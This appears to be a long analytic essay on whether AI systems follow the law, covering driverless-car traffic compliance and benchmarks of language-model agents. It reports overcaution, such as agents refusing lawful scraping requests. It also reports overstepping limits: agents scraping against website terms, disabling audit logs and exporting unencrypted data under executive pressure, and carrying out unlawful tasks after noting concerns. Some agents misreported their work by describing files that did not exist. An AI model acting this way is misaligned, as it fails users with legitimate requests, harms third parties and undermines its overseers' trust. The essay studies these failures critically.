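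The public's verdict is usually less decisive. Participants in these experiments saw a short notice and a stated purpose, but no earlier decisions, statutory definitions or other laws. In many countries, restaurants have to admit service dogs, so Louis would be entitled to his table even if every participant thought he had broken the rule. If the notice in Paula's case were a criminal statute, most people might want to convict her because of the noise, but a court that refused to reason by analogy would have to acquit her. A model that agreed with the public would be wrong about the law in both cases.

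People with legal training also disagree with one another, so their answers don't provide a single standard for testing models. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy of each. Any two annotators gave the same answer 69 per cent of the time. Agreement among the three was 0.47 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Leading models agreed with the annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. That is a respectable result, but the task was to describe judges' reasoning, which a model can do well without being able to assess whether the reasoning is sound.

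Zheng and colleagues used a majority and a dissenting opinion from each of 110 cases, in which judges with the same facts and statutes had reached opposite answers. When given only the facts and the legal question, the models gave the majority's answer 91 per cent of the time. They may have been repeating outcomes from their training data, because the Court had decided all of these cases by June 2025 and the opinions are public. Their agreement with the majority is therefore uncertain evidence of legal correctness, even though the majority's answer is the law. A fair test would need disputes that courts decided after the models' training ended.

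## Automated vehicles and road traffic law

Driverless cars must follow the law on public roads every day, under observation by police officers, regulators and bus cameras. A car can obey every rule its programmers encoded and still drive unlawfully, even though traffic law ought to suit a compliance checker. Traffic rules are short and concrete, seldom change, and rarely refer to anyone's state of mind.

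### More than a list of rules

*Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites Henry Prakken's study of the difficulties that Dutch traffic law creates for AI. The Netherlands has a detailed code of traffic rules under a Road Traffic Act. Article 5 of the Act forbids endangering or impeding traffic.

Exceptions are the easy part of encoding traffic law. Dutch drivers must keep as far right as possible, but not in a traffic jam on a motorway, and a police officer's directions override both rules. Defeasible logic can express this by ranking the rules. The traffic code supplies many of the rankings, such as traffic signs over general rules, traffic lights over priority signs, and temporary signs over permanent ones. But the code didn't settle whether a driver changing lanes has to give way to traffic that would otherwise have to give way to her. The Dutch Supreme Court decided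 in 2002 that she does, so an encoder who read only the legislation would miss that ranking.

Open standards are harder to check. An amber light, for example, means stop unless the car is too close to stop reasonably. Article 5 covers dangerous conduct that no specific rule mentions, and makes an exception to a specific rule when following it would endanger or hold up other people. A car can therefore break the law by being too careful. In 2015 California police stopped a Google car that was doing 24 miles per hour in a 35 zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped the car's speed at 25 for safety. A program that checked only the speed limit would have found nothing wrong, but California also forbids driving slowly enough to impede normal traffic unless there is a good reason.

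Liability law adds duties that traffic rules don't state. In the Netherlands, the owner of a car that injures a cyclist or pedestrian normally has to pay damages unless the accident was due to force majeure, which courts rarely accept. They expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes, and one court remarked that cyclists without lights are not unusual in a city like Amsterdam. To avoid liability for its owner, an automated car therefore has to slow down where there could be cyclists it hasn't yet detected.

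Finally, people accept some departures from the rules. Drivers go slightly over the limit when everyone around them does, or pass a stationary vehicle where they may not change lanes, if nothing is coming. This is a reason to let the rules guide a car without letting them decide everything it does. The car's designers still need to know what the law requires so they can tell when the car departs from it. Even if the car learned to drive from examples and contains no explicit traffic rules, testers need those requirements to compare its driving with.

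### A safe distance in metres and seconds

German law requires drivers to keep a distance from the vehicle ahead that is "generally" large enough to stop safely if that vehicle brakes suddenly, in the translation used by *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a driving planner based on a language model. The rule doesn't clearly define this distance. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff point out in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* that the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty behind many national codes, doesn't clearly define it either.

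Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turn the rule into a formula. They first collect the relevant statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, then restate the rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers can check it. Only then do they define predicates and write the formula. Slightly simplified, it is:

$$
G\big(SameLane \wedge Ahead \wedge \neg O_{[0,3]}\,CutInStarts \;\Rightarrow\; SafeDistance\big)
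$$

$G$ means "at every moment", and $O_{[0,3]}$ means "at some moment in the last 3 seconds". If another vehicle is ahead in the same lane, and didn't start cutting in within the last 3 seconds, the car must be keeping a safe distance from it. (Governatori's doubts about temporal logic concerned permissions and compensated violations, and this rule has neither.)

The safe distance comes from the physics of braking:

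$$
d = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_a^2}{2b_a} + v\,t
$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_a$ is the speed of the vehicle ahead, $b$ and $b_a$ are how hard each can brake, and $t$ is the car's reaction time. The first term is the car's braking distance, the second is the braking distance of the vehicle ahead, and the third is how far the car travels before it starts to brake. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car can brake at 10 m/s² and the vehicle ahead at 10.5 m/s², and that the car reacts in 0.3 seconds.

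Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres an hour. Then

$$
d = 45.0 - 42.9 + 9.0 \approx 11.1 \text{ metres}
$$

which the car covers in about 0.4 seconds. A gap of 12 metres complies and a gap of 11 doesn't. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers:

| Change to the example | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 11.1 m |
| The car can brake at only 8 m/s² | 22.4 m |
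| The reaction time is 1 second, as for a person | 32.1 m |
| The vehicle ahead is travelling at 20 m/s | 35.0 m |

Now another vehicle, also travelling at 30 metres per second, cuts in 8 metres ahead. The car has 3 seconds to restore a safe distance. If it brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s² for 2 seconds, it slows to 29 metres per second and the gap grows to 9 metres. The required distance shrinks to 7.9 metres because the car is now slower than the vehicle ahead. The car therefore complies with a second to spare. If it keeps its speed instead, it is in violation once the 3 seconds are up.

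The formula makes a vague rule checkable, but the German statute contains none of its numbers. The formula also omits the statute's word "generally". It applies at every moment except during cut-ins, whereas a court could presumably recognise other exceptions.

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on recordings, each several seconds long, of more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly on German motorways. Only 63 per cent of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, and the true figure is probably lower because the formula assumed that human drivers react in only 0.3 seconds. A car trained to copy this traffic would therefore learn to follow too closely. Of the same vehicles, 78 per cent kept to the speed limit and about 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested.

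The recordings contained no traffic jams, so the rule about leaving a lane free for ambulances in a jam never applied, and every vehicle counted as obeying it. The hospital that had no reports to sign got a perfect score for the same reason.

### The same rules for people and cars

Few drivers could read that formula. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, want a single set of rules that both people and cars can use. They encoded rules 170 to 183 of the UK's Highway Code, which cover junctions, in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into Prolog. A car can query the Prolog version before it enters a junction, and the program can give its answer and reasoning in English.

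They tested the rules in a simulation with three roads and two junctions, one with traffic lights and one with stop signs. It contains cars, ambulances and pedestrians, and some of the simulated human drivers speed. Checking for violations takes two steps:

1. A monitor, which stands in for a camera or a police officer, sees only outward facts such as the colour of the light and the vehicle's speed. If the light is red and the vehicle hasn't stopped, the monitor records a potential violation.
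2. A validator, which may know more about the vehicle, asks whether it had permission to enter. If it didn't, the violation is punishable. If it did, the violation is "mitigated" and there is no penalty.

A car and an ambulance that drive through the same red light therefore get the same report from the monitor but different verdicts from the validator. This division of work is sensible because a camera can't detect whether an exception applies.

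The label "mitigated violation" is misleading, because an ambulance with permission to pass a red light hasn't broken the rule. Sartor and colleagues also mention a driver who speeds in a medical emergency. Unlike the ambulance, she does break the rule, but she escapes the penalty because she has an excuse. The validator checks only for permission, so under the rules printed in the paper it would class her violation as punishable.

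The system assumes that the vehicle's sensor readings are correct, and someone has to define open terms for it. Under Rule 171, drivers at a stop sign are to wait for a "safe gap" in the traffic, a term that raises the same questions as a safe distance. Much of the Highway Code is also advice about what a driver "should" do, such as taking extra care, and Sartor and colleagues accept that a machine may need additional rules to follow such advice. The simulation shows that the parts work together, but it doesn't measure how often the verdicts would be right on real roads.

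A Queensland project came closer to testing that. According to *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, Bhuiyan encoded the state's overtaking rules, ran them on simulated manoeuvres and had experts in the field interpret the simulations.

### The lorry and the solid line

A lorry has stopped in a car's lane, and a solid line forbids crossing into the oncoming lane. To get past, the car would have to drive 40 metres on the wrong side at 5 metres per second, which takes 8 seconds. An oncoming vehicle doing 15 metres per second would cover 120 metres in that time. The car therefore needs at least 160 metres of visibly empty road before it pulls out, the sum of the two distances.

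If the designers made not crossing the line a hard constraint, the car waits behind the lorry for as long as the lorry stays there. If they also made not impeding traffic a hard constraint, and a queue forms behind the car, the planner cannot find a plan that satisfies both.

Designers could rank the rules instead. Maierhofer and colleagues mention "rulebooks", which order rules by importance for cases where a car can't obey them all. In the simplest version, the car picks the plan that does best on the most important rule and uses the next rule only to break a tie. Even if avoiding collisions comes first, the designers still have to decide whether respecting the line matters more than avoiding delay.

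A purposive reading depends on what the line is for. The line is presumably there to prevent head-on collisions where drivers can't see far enough to overtake, so the car may cross if its sensors show that the road is clear.

Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code offers a more direct solution by letting a driver cross a solid white line to pass a stationary vehicle if this is necessary and the road is clear.

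| Design | Lorry pauses for 10 seconds, 200 m clear | Lorry has broken down, 200 m clear | Lorry has broken down, bend after 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line as a hard constraint | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Line ranked above delay | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Delay ranked above line | Crosses | Crosses | Waits |
| Purposive reading | Crosses | Crosses | Waits |
| British exception | Probably waits | Crosses | Waits |

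Ranking compliance with the line above avoiding delay looks no better than a hard constraint here, but it would let the car swerve over the line to avoid a child. The reverse ranking would let the car cross to avoid any delay, however short. The purposive reading has the same result because it depends only on the line's purpose, which has nothing to do with a short wait. It also relies on the car's own view of the road, though the highway authority may have drawn the line there because drivers misjudge what they can see.

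The British exception gives the most sensible answers because its drafters considered both the need to pass and the danger. A checker can apply it by matching its conditions to the facts, although someone still has to interpret "necessary". Without that word, a car could cross the line to pass a whole queue at a red light, since every vehicle in it is stationary.

Where the law has no such exception, a car that crosses is in the same position as the robot with the defibrillator. The car has committed a violation if the rules are ranked, but not on the purposive reading. Under Dutch law, one could argue either that Article 5 makes an exception because waiting impedes traffic, or that crossing is illegal and the police overlook it.

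### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving Beta, had a setting that allowed a breach of traffic law that people often overlook. Cars could roll through junctions with stop signs on every approach at up to 5.6 miles per hour, but only on roads with speed limits of 30 miles per hour or less, when visibility was good and the software detected no relevant traffic, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. After meetings with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles in early 2022 and disabled the feature with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature.

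The software seems to have done what its designers intended. They had evidently considered the purpose of a stop sign, and they chose conditions like those in which a police officer might let a driver off. But an officer decides about one driver after the event, whereas Tesla decided in advance for tens of thousands of cars, without the agreement of any legislature or court. Some programmers in the speed-limit experiment made a similar choice when they built in a tolerance.

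### Waymo and the school buses

US states generally require drivers to stop for a school bus showing flashing red lights while children get on or off. On 17 October 2025 NHTSA opened an evaluation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), of an estimated 2,000 vehicles run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. A news report had described a Waymo car that stopped beside a bus and then drove around the front of it while students were getting off. In a statement quoted in ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said the car had approached from an angle where the lights and stop sign weren't visible. If so, the car lacked a fact it needed to apply the rule.

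Waymo then found a different fault, which it described in a recall report on 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep a car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. When a car had stopped for a bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to this behaviour and no collisions.

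The features had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. It appeared only after a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which led it to wrongly classify the cars as blocking buses. The cars moved because of this error and because the software ranked getting out of the way above staying stopped. Correcting either error would probably have kept them in place. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix that corrected the ranking, which is the safer choice because predictions will sometimes be wrong.

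Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, one while a student was still crossing the road. It asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer said the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Checking that claim would require knowing how often Waymo's cars and human drivers each pass illegally when they meet a stopped bus.

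The violations continued in Austin on 12 January 2026. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

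The car behaved cautiously. It stopped and, because it was unsure, asked a human assistant, as a checker should do with a hard question. This question was not hard, but the assistant answered it wrongly. Changing the ranking of rules could not have prevented this, since a car has no reason to stay stopped once its software has recorded that the bus has no active signals. The designers could have made the car stay stopped if its cameras showed flashing lights, whatever the assistant answered, but then the assistant could no longer correct a false alarm.

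On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had improved its cars' behaviour significantly and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but some illegal passes could have gone unnoticed or uncited. NHTSA has yet to establish what caused the later incidents.

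### How the law has responded

Traffic enforcement relies on having a driver to ticket. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because it had no driver. California's Assembly Bill 1777 partly addresses this problem. From 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to its manufacturer, which must report it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice isn't itself a fine, but it gives the department a record of each company's violations. This is useful because a fault in shared software can make every car in a fleet repeat the same violation.

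Regulators also judge driverless cars by open-ended standards. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had exercised "appropriate caution", given that it was close to the school at drop-off time and young pedestrians were present. The investigators planned to check whether the car kept to the speed limit, but the answer won't settle whether it was cautious enough.

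Britain has written such a standard into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself safely and legally. The Act counts it as driving legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Someone still has to decide how low is acceptable, and whether illegally passing a school bus should count the same as crossing a line to get around a lorry.

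Using a careful and competent driver as the benchmark makes a practical difference. On 12 January, a Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the school bus in Austin. The Waymo car drove no worse than the other five, but a careful and competent driver would have waited.

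## Whether AI agents obey the rules they can read

Waymo's engineers gave its cars their traffic rules in advance. An agent built on a language model often has to look for the rules itself, for instance by opening a website's terms of service before it copies anything. To act lawfully, it needs three abilities:

1. finding the rule that governs the action
2. applying the rule correctly to the facts
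3. acting on the verdict

An agent may commit the same unlawful act for different reasons, and the remedies differ. Better search helps an agent that never opens the terms, and better legal reasoning helps one that misreads them. Neither helps if the agent concludes that an action is forbidden and goes ahead anyway.

In 2026, agents that AI laboratories were testing broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Agents therefore act unlawfully outside simulations too, but simulations are still the best place to find out which ability an agent lacks. Since 2025, researchers have published several benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, that record whether an agent breaks a legal rule during a task.

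### Applying a rule without acting on it

When a language model judges a vignette about a dog in a restaurant, it only needs to be able to apply a rule. The researcher supplies the rule and the facts, and the task ends when the model gives its verdict. Some legal benchmarks work the same way. *AIReg-Bench* (2025), for example, compares models' and legal experts' assessments of compliance with the EU's AI Act.

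*PrivaCI-Bench* (2025) tested models on privacy cases and on cases built from the AI Act's official compliance checker. On the AI Act cases, the models couldn't distinguish conduct the Act permits from conduct it doesn't cover. An agent might go ahead in either case, but the distinction matters because another law may apply where the Act doesn't. An agent that treats "not applicable" as "permitted" has no reason to look for that other law. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

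### Scraping websites that forbid it

Testing all three abilities requires an agent that can look up a rule and then obey or break it. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) built such a test around scraping, the automated copying of website content. They asked six agents to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites.

A website's operator can forbid scraping in the terms of service, a contract written for people, in robots.txt, a short file that specifies which pages automated visitors may fetch, or in both. The researchers used GPT-5.2 to label the terms and a small program to label the robots.txt files. They then checked a 15 per cent sample by hand and agreed with about 98 per cent of the labels. At least one of the two documents prohibited scraping on 1,626 websites, and neither did on the other 269.

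Each agent could use a tool for fetching web pages up to five times per website. It could open the terms and robots.txt freely. Fetching any other page from a website that prohibited scraping counted as a violation.

The researchers tried eight prompts. The neutral one just told the agent to scrape the landing page, and five of the six agents almost always did. The exception, Grok, complied with the prohibition 11 per cent of the time. Adding that most websites have legal terms about scraping made little difference, and no agent exceeded 6 per cent. The table gives compliance on the 1,626 prohibited websites under three of the other prompts:

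| Agent | Links to both documents | Full text and a strong legal warning | Told to ignore both documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |

Even without the warning, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 each complied more than 70 per cent of the time when the text of the two documents was pasted into the prompt, although Qwen complied only 2.9 per cent of the time. But few people who want a web page copied will first paste in a contract of several thousand words, so the neutral prompt is probably closest to what an ordinary user would type.

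### The agents opened the rules and scraped anyway

When given links to the rules, the agents usually opened them. GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms 83 per cent of the time, yet it complied on only 14 per cent of the prohibited websites. Even if all its refusals came after it opened the terms, it refused in only about one in six of the runs in which it opened them.

To find out why agents broke the rules, Imperial and colleagues sampled 1,260 violations, 30 for each agent under each prompt except the one that told agents to ignore the rules. The agents gave a reason in 535 of these, and another language model sorted the reasons into types. In almost 70 per cent of those 535 cases, the agent had found no ban in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. In another 18.5 per cent, it had misread the terms as permitting scraping. In under 1 per cent, the agent said the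 terms weren't legally binding.

Relying only on robots.txt is a serious mistake, because 1,024 of the 1,626 websites that prohibit scraping do so only in their terms. An agent that obeyed every robots.txt file but never read any terms would comply on the other 602, or 37 per cent. The mistake is understandable, since robots.txt is the document written for machines. But the absence of a prohibition in one document doesn't mean that the action is permitted, just as a program's failure to prove a duty doesn't prove that there is none.

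Imperial and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly failed at interpreting the rules and seldom rejected them. The reasons agents stated fit this conclusion, but in more than half of the violations they gave no reason. A stated reason also may not be the real cause. An agent trained to finish its task could cite robots.txt because that file gives the convenient answer, much as a delivery robot could search the purposes of a park rule until it found one that let it in.

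The tool agents used to fetch the rules also cut off every page after 8,000 characters, whereas the researchers pasted in up to 100,000 characters of terms. Some of the improvement from pasting may have come from agents seeing the relevant clause for the first time.

Some of the links were wrong as well. The link to Microsoft's terms led to a page about recycling. Claude noticed, reported that it couldn't verify the real terms, and scraped the website. The terms of the car-hire company Budget didn't load in a form that the tool could read, and Claude refused to scrape that website because it couldn't confirm that scraping was allowed. It had treated unknown terms as permission in one case and as a prohibition in the other, and the benchmark marked both decisions wrong.

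### Refusing lawful requests

Claude's 99.7 per cent compliance when told to ignore the rules is the highest figure in the study, but it is very weak evidence of legal judgement, because under the same prompt Claude also refused to scrape 98.5 per cent of the websites that had no prohibition. A benchmark containing only websites with a prohibition would not have revealed this over-refusal.

One way to measure whether an agent responds to the rules is to subtract its refusal rate on websites without a prohibition from its refusal rate on websites with one. An agent that refused on every website with a prohibition and on none without one would score 100 points. An agent that always refused, never refused or refused at random would score about 0.

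| Who decided, and under which prompt | Refused where prohibited | Refused where not prohibited | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, told to comply with the rules | 40.1% | 16.4% | 23.7 |
| Claude, full text pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Claude, told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Gemini, full text pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
| Gemini, told to ignore the rules | 41.6% | 27.7% | 13.9 |
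| People, neutral prompt | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People, strong legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

Claude and Gemini refused more of the forbidden requests and fewer of the lawful ones when given the text of the rules, which suggests that they can apply such rules reasonably well when they have the text.

Imperial and colleagues read Claude's responses to the "ignore" prompt and found blanket refusals with no reasoning about the particular website. They suspect that the instruction triggered a safety mechanism. If a website doesn't forbid scraping, an instruction to ignore its terms doesn't make scraping it unlawful, though it is somewhat reasonable to distrust a user who gives that instruction. The paper's abstract includes the 98.5 per cent figure but omits that it comes from this prompt alone. With the full text in the prompt, Claude's over-refusal rate was 7 to 8 per cent.

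### Were people any better?

The researchers also gave the task to 180 people, who each decided whether to scrape 15 websites. Under the neutral prompt, people complied 48.9 per cent of the time, while most agents were near zero. The rates were closer under the strong legal warning, at 65.1 per cent for people and between 14 and 86 per cent for the agents. In their abstract, Imperial and colleagues call people's compliance "comparable" to that of the agents, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

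That doesn't establish that people respect the law more. Their screen showed two buttons, one to scrape and one marked "Do not scrape", so refusing was an obvious option, whereas the agents received only an instruction to scrape. Under the neutral prompt, people also had no buttons for opening the website's rules. They refused 38.9 per cent of the lawful requests too, so their caution had little to do with what each website allowed.

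Reading the rules seemed to improve compliance. Where scraping was prohibited, people complied 67.1 per cent of the time when they had opened the terms and 55.7 per cent when they hadn't. But they weren't randomly assigned to open the terms, so those who did may already have been more careful.

### When a lawful option always exists

An agent that refuses to scrape a website fails its user, which gives it a reason to break the rule. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) removed that reason by giving agents a lawful way to complete the task. The agents had to choose one of 200 photographs for a hiking company's website, its T-shirts and caps, or a presentation to investors. Half were public-domain photographs from the US National Park Service, and half were copyrighted stock photographs.

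The design guarantees that for every task $I$ there is a set of lawful pictures that would do the job:

$$
\forall I,\ \exists S_{safe} \neq \emptyset \ \text{ such that } S_{safe} \text{ satisfies } I \text{ and every picture in it is lawful to use}
$$

The researchers paired each public-domain photograph with a copyrighted one of similar content and quality, so an agent gave up nothing by obeying the law. The agent couldn't tell from the images which one was copyrighted, but it had a tool that displayed each file's copyright notice.

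Hui and colleagues tested 11 models under four prompts, with 240 runs for each combination of task and prompt. These are the percentages of runs that ended with a copyrighted picture in the website task:

| | Neutral | Told to respect copyright | Told to hurry | Told to hurry and not to worry about copyright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38.3 | 10.8 | 40.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40.4 | 12.9 | 42.5 | 25.8 |
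| Llama-4-Scout | 49.6 | 24.2 | 53.3 | 64.6 |
| People | 35.7 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 46.7 |

Since half the pictures were copyrighted, an agent that chose blindly would violate the rule about 50 per cent of the time. The neutral results are therefore close to what indifference to copyright would produce. Suppose an agent checks the notice and obeys it in a share $q$ of runs and otherwise picks at random. Its violation rate is then

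$$
V = \frac{1-q}{2}
$$

For Claude, this gives a $q$ of about 23 per cent under the neutral prompt and 78 per cent when the prompt mentioned copyright. Any legal information in the reminder was also available in the files, so most of the improvement must have come from getting the agent to look there or to act on what it found.

When told not to worry about copyright, Llama-4-Scout picked copyrighted pictures 64.6 per cent of the time, more than expected by chance, even though the researchers had matched the photographs for quality. Given the same instruction, every proprietary model violated the rule less often than under the neutral prompt. Hui and colleagues suggest that any mention of copyright, even a dismissive one, may make these models more careful. In this test a careful model could choose another picture, while in the scraping test Claude's only cautious option was to refuse.

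The researchers read through 100 violations by three of the models and sorted the causes:

- In about 45 per cent, the agent never checked a copyright notice.
- In about 25 per cent, it checked and then went wrong. Some agents assumed that a picture in the project folder must already be licensed. Others looked at so many files that they lost track of which ones were restricted.
- In about 10 per cent, it recognised the risk and put the user's wishes first.

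The rest varied, and included cases where agents justified their choice by describing a file that didn't exist. So most of these violations came from not finding the rule or misapplying it, and fewer came from knowingly disobeying it, though this classification relies on the reasoning the models wrote down.

Under the neutral prompt, people did about as badly as the better models, with an average violation rate of 36.3 per cent over the three tasks. When asked to respect copyright, they almost never chose a restricted picture, with rates of 0, 6.6 and 0 per cent. The 176 participants were split among 12 combinations of task and prompt, which means fewer than 15 for each if everyone did one task, so the 6.6 per cent is probably a single person. People's exact rates are therefore uncertain, but no model's rate was below 9.6 per cent on any task.

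### Choosing the settings of a tool

*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents choose lawful settings when they use ordinary software. In one scenario, an agent working for a car insurer has to summarise a video of an accident, including the relevant sounds. The audio tool can detect horns, collisions and voices. The benchmark counts switching on voice detection as a GDPR violation, because doing so processes personal data without a legal basis.

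The benchmark has 600 requests in areas such as data protection, copyright and discrimination. The researchers generated them from 60 requests that they wrote by hand. Seven models from 2025 acted lawfully in 38 to 55 per cent of the runs that counted. The ranking of the models is uncertain because their margins of error overlap.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best performer, performed almost the same when given the text of the relevant laws. Pasting in the rules had a large effect in the scraping test, probably because website terms often ban scraping explicitly, whereas the GDPR doesn't mention dashcams. Even with the text, the agent still has to work out that detecting voices means processing personal data and that no legal basis covers it.

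The test's instructions also pushed agents towards violations. They told agents to be as comprehensive as possible and not to ask for permission, so an agent that was unsure whether a policyholder had consented couldn't easily check. Lichkovski and colleagues acknowledge that the GDPR allows some processing without consent, such as when a company has a legitimate interest. An insurer investigating a crash might well claim one, so some of the actions counted as violations may have been lawful.

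### An order from the chief executive

The clearest evidence that agents can know a rule and still break it comes from tests that change the pressure on an agent but keep the rules the same. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Beyond Goodhart's Law*, using MAC-Bench, a benchmark whose 847 rules come from data protection laws, the AI Act and computer security standards. Every agent received a charter with instructions to follow such rules, then did office tasks in a simulated company with databases and files. The researchers scored the whole record of each agent's actions, giving more weight to serious violations.

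When requests applied no pressure, six models scored between 94 and 99 per cent for compliance. The researchers then rewrote the requests to come from a senior executive, have a tight deadline, or both. GPT-5 fell from 99 per cent to 40 per cent when the request came from an executive, and to 63 per cent under a deadline. Under both pressures, twelve models scored between 18 and 52 per cent but still completed at least 81 per cent of their tasks. Agents skipped security checks, turned off audit logs and exported unencrypted data.

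A model that scores 99 per cent on calm requests can evidently find and apply the rules well enough, so the drop seems to come from the third ability. Part of the drop may have another explanation. Some of the rules come from security standards rather than statutes, and while a chief executive can't waive the GDPR, she may be able to waive her company's own security procedures. An agent that accepted her order might have concluded that the rule no longer applied.

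Scores also depended on how developers organised the agents. Under combined pressure, GPT-4o scored 72 per cent when it worked alone and wrote out its reasoning before each action, but 39 per cent in a team where a coordinator assigned subtasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent told only to write a database query overlooks the policy on who may see the data.

Language models also extracted the rules from the legal texts and built the scenarios. Law students and programmers made structural mistakes when they encoded a short excerpt of bankruptcy law, so an automatic encoding of 847 rules probably contains some errors. These errors would affect the scores both with and without pressure, so the drop under pressure is more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

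### Tasks that nobody could complete lawfully

The Dutch non-profit Aithos took the opposite approach to Copyright-Bench with LARA, a test in which an agent can reach its goal only by breaking the law. According to Raconteur, the tasks included selling premium services to vulnerable customers, inferring employees' emotions from their emails, and booking appointments without telling the receptionist that the caller was an AI. Aithos ran more than 3,000 trials with 12 models. AI judges compared each agent's conduct with the wording of the law, and lawyers and other experts then spent over 50 hours reviewing the findings, SecurityBrief UK reports.

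Claude Opus 4.7 complied most often, in 54 per cent of cases, followed by GPT-5.5 in 38 per cent; Kimi K2.6 complied least often, in 7 per cent. No model ever refused to exploit elderly customers or to infer emotions at work, both of which the AI Act bans. Many agents noted ethical concerns but carried on, which is direct evidence that they failed to act on a verdict, or at least on a doubt.

Desmarais (2026) went further in the press article *AI agents actively ignore EU law to achieve goals, study finds*, writing that the agents "actively resist" EU regulation to get what they want. But the agents hadn't chosen these goals; they were following instructions that they had no lawful way to carry out. LARA measures how often a model declines an unlawful job, and its scores don't predict how often the model would break the law in a job that it could do lawfully.

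It also can't detect over-refusal. An agent that refused everything would get very different results from the five tests:

| Benchmark | Is there a lawful way to do the task? | Result for an agent that always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| ScrapeBench | On 269 of the 1,895 websites | Full compliance and total over-refusal |
| Copyright-Bench | Always | No violations and no completed tasks |
| EU-Agent-Bench | Always, according to its designers | None, because runs without the required tool call don't count |
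| MAC-Bench | Often only at some cost to the task | Probably high compliance and no completed tasks |
| LARA | Never | Full compliance |

A company that chose its agent by LARA score alone could end up with one that refuses to answer the phone.

### Answer keys that follow the wording

All five benchmarks need an answer key, and the easiest key to defend follows the rules' explicit wording. This limits what they can show about whether agents can judge by a rule's purpose. Suppose a blind man asks his agent to fetch a shop's landing page and read it aloud. The shop's terms forbid automated access, presumably to stop competitors from copying its prices. As with Louis's service dog, the rule's wording covers the agent but its purpose doesn't, and ScrapeBench would record a violation.

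Some of the labels go beyond the wording of the terms. The researchers instructed GPT-5.2 to label scraping as prohibited whenever a website's terms prohibited copying or reproducing content, even if the terms never mentioned scraping or bots. That reading is defensible, since scraping involves copying. But a browser also copies a page to display it, so an agent that read the clause more narrowly wasn't obviously wrong. Some of the agents counted as misreading the terms may only have disagreed with the label.

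The same goes for websites with no explicit ban, where the benchmark counts every refusal as over-refusal. Imperial and colleagues note that scraping can't be presumed lawful just because the terms are silent on it, although that silence lowers the risk of a breach of contract. They don't claim that any agent in their study broke the law. Whether terms of service are enforceable depends on the country, the purpose of the scraping and several other areas of law.

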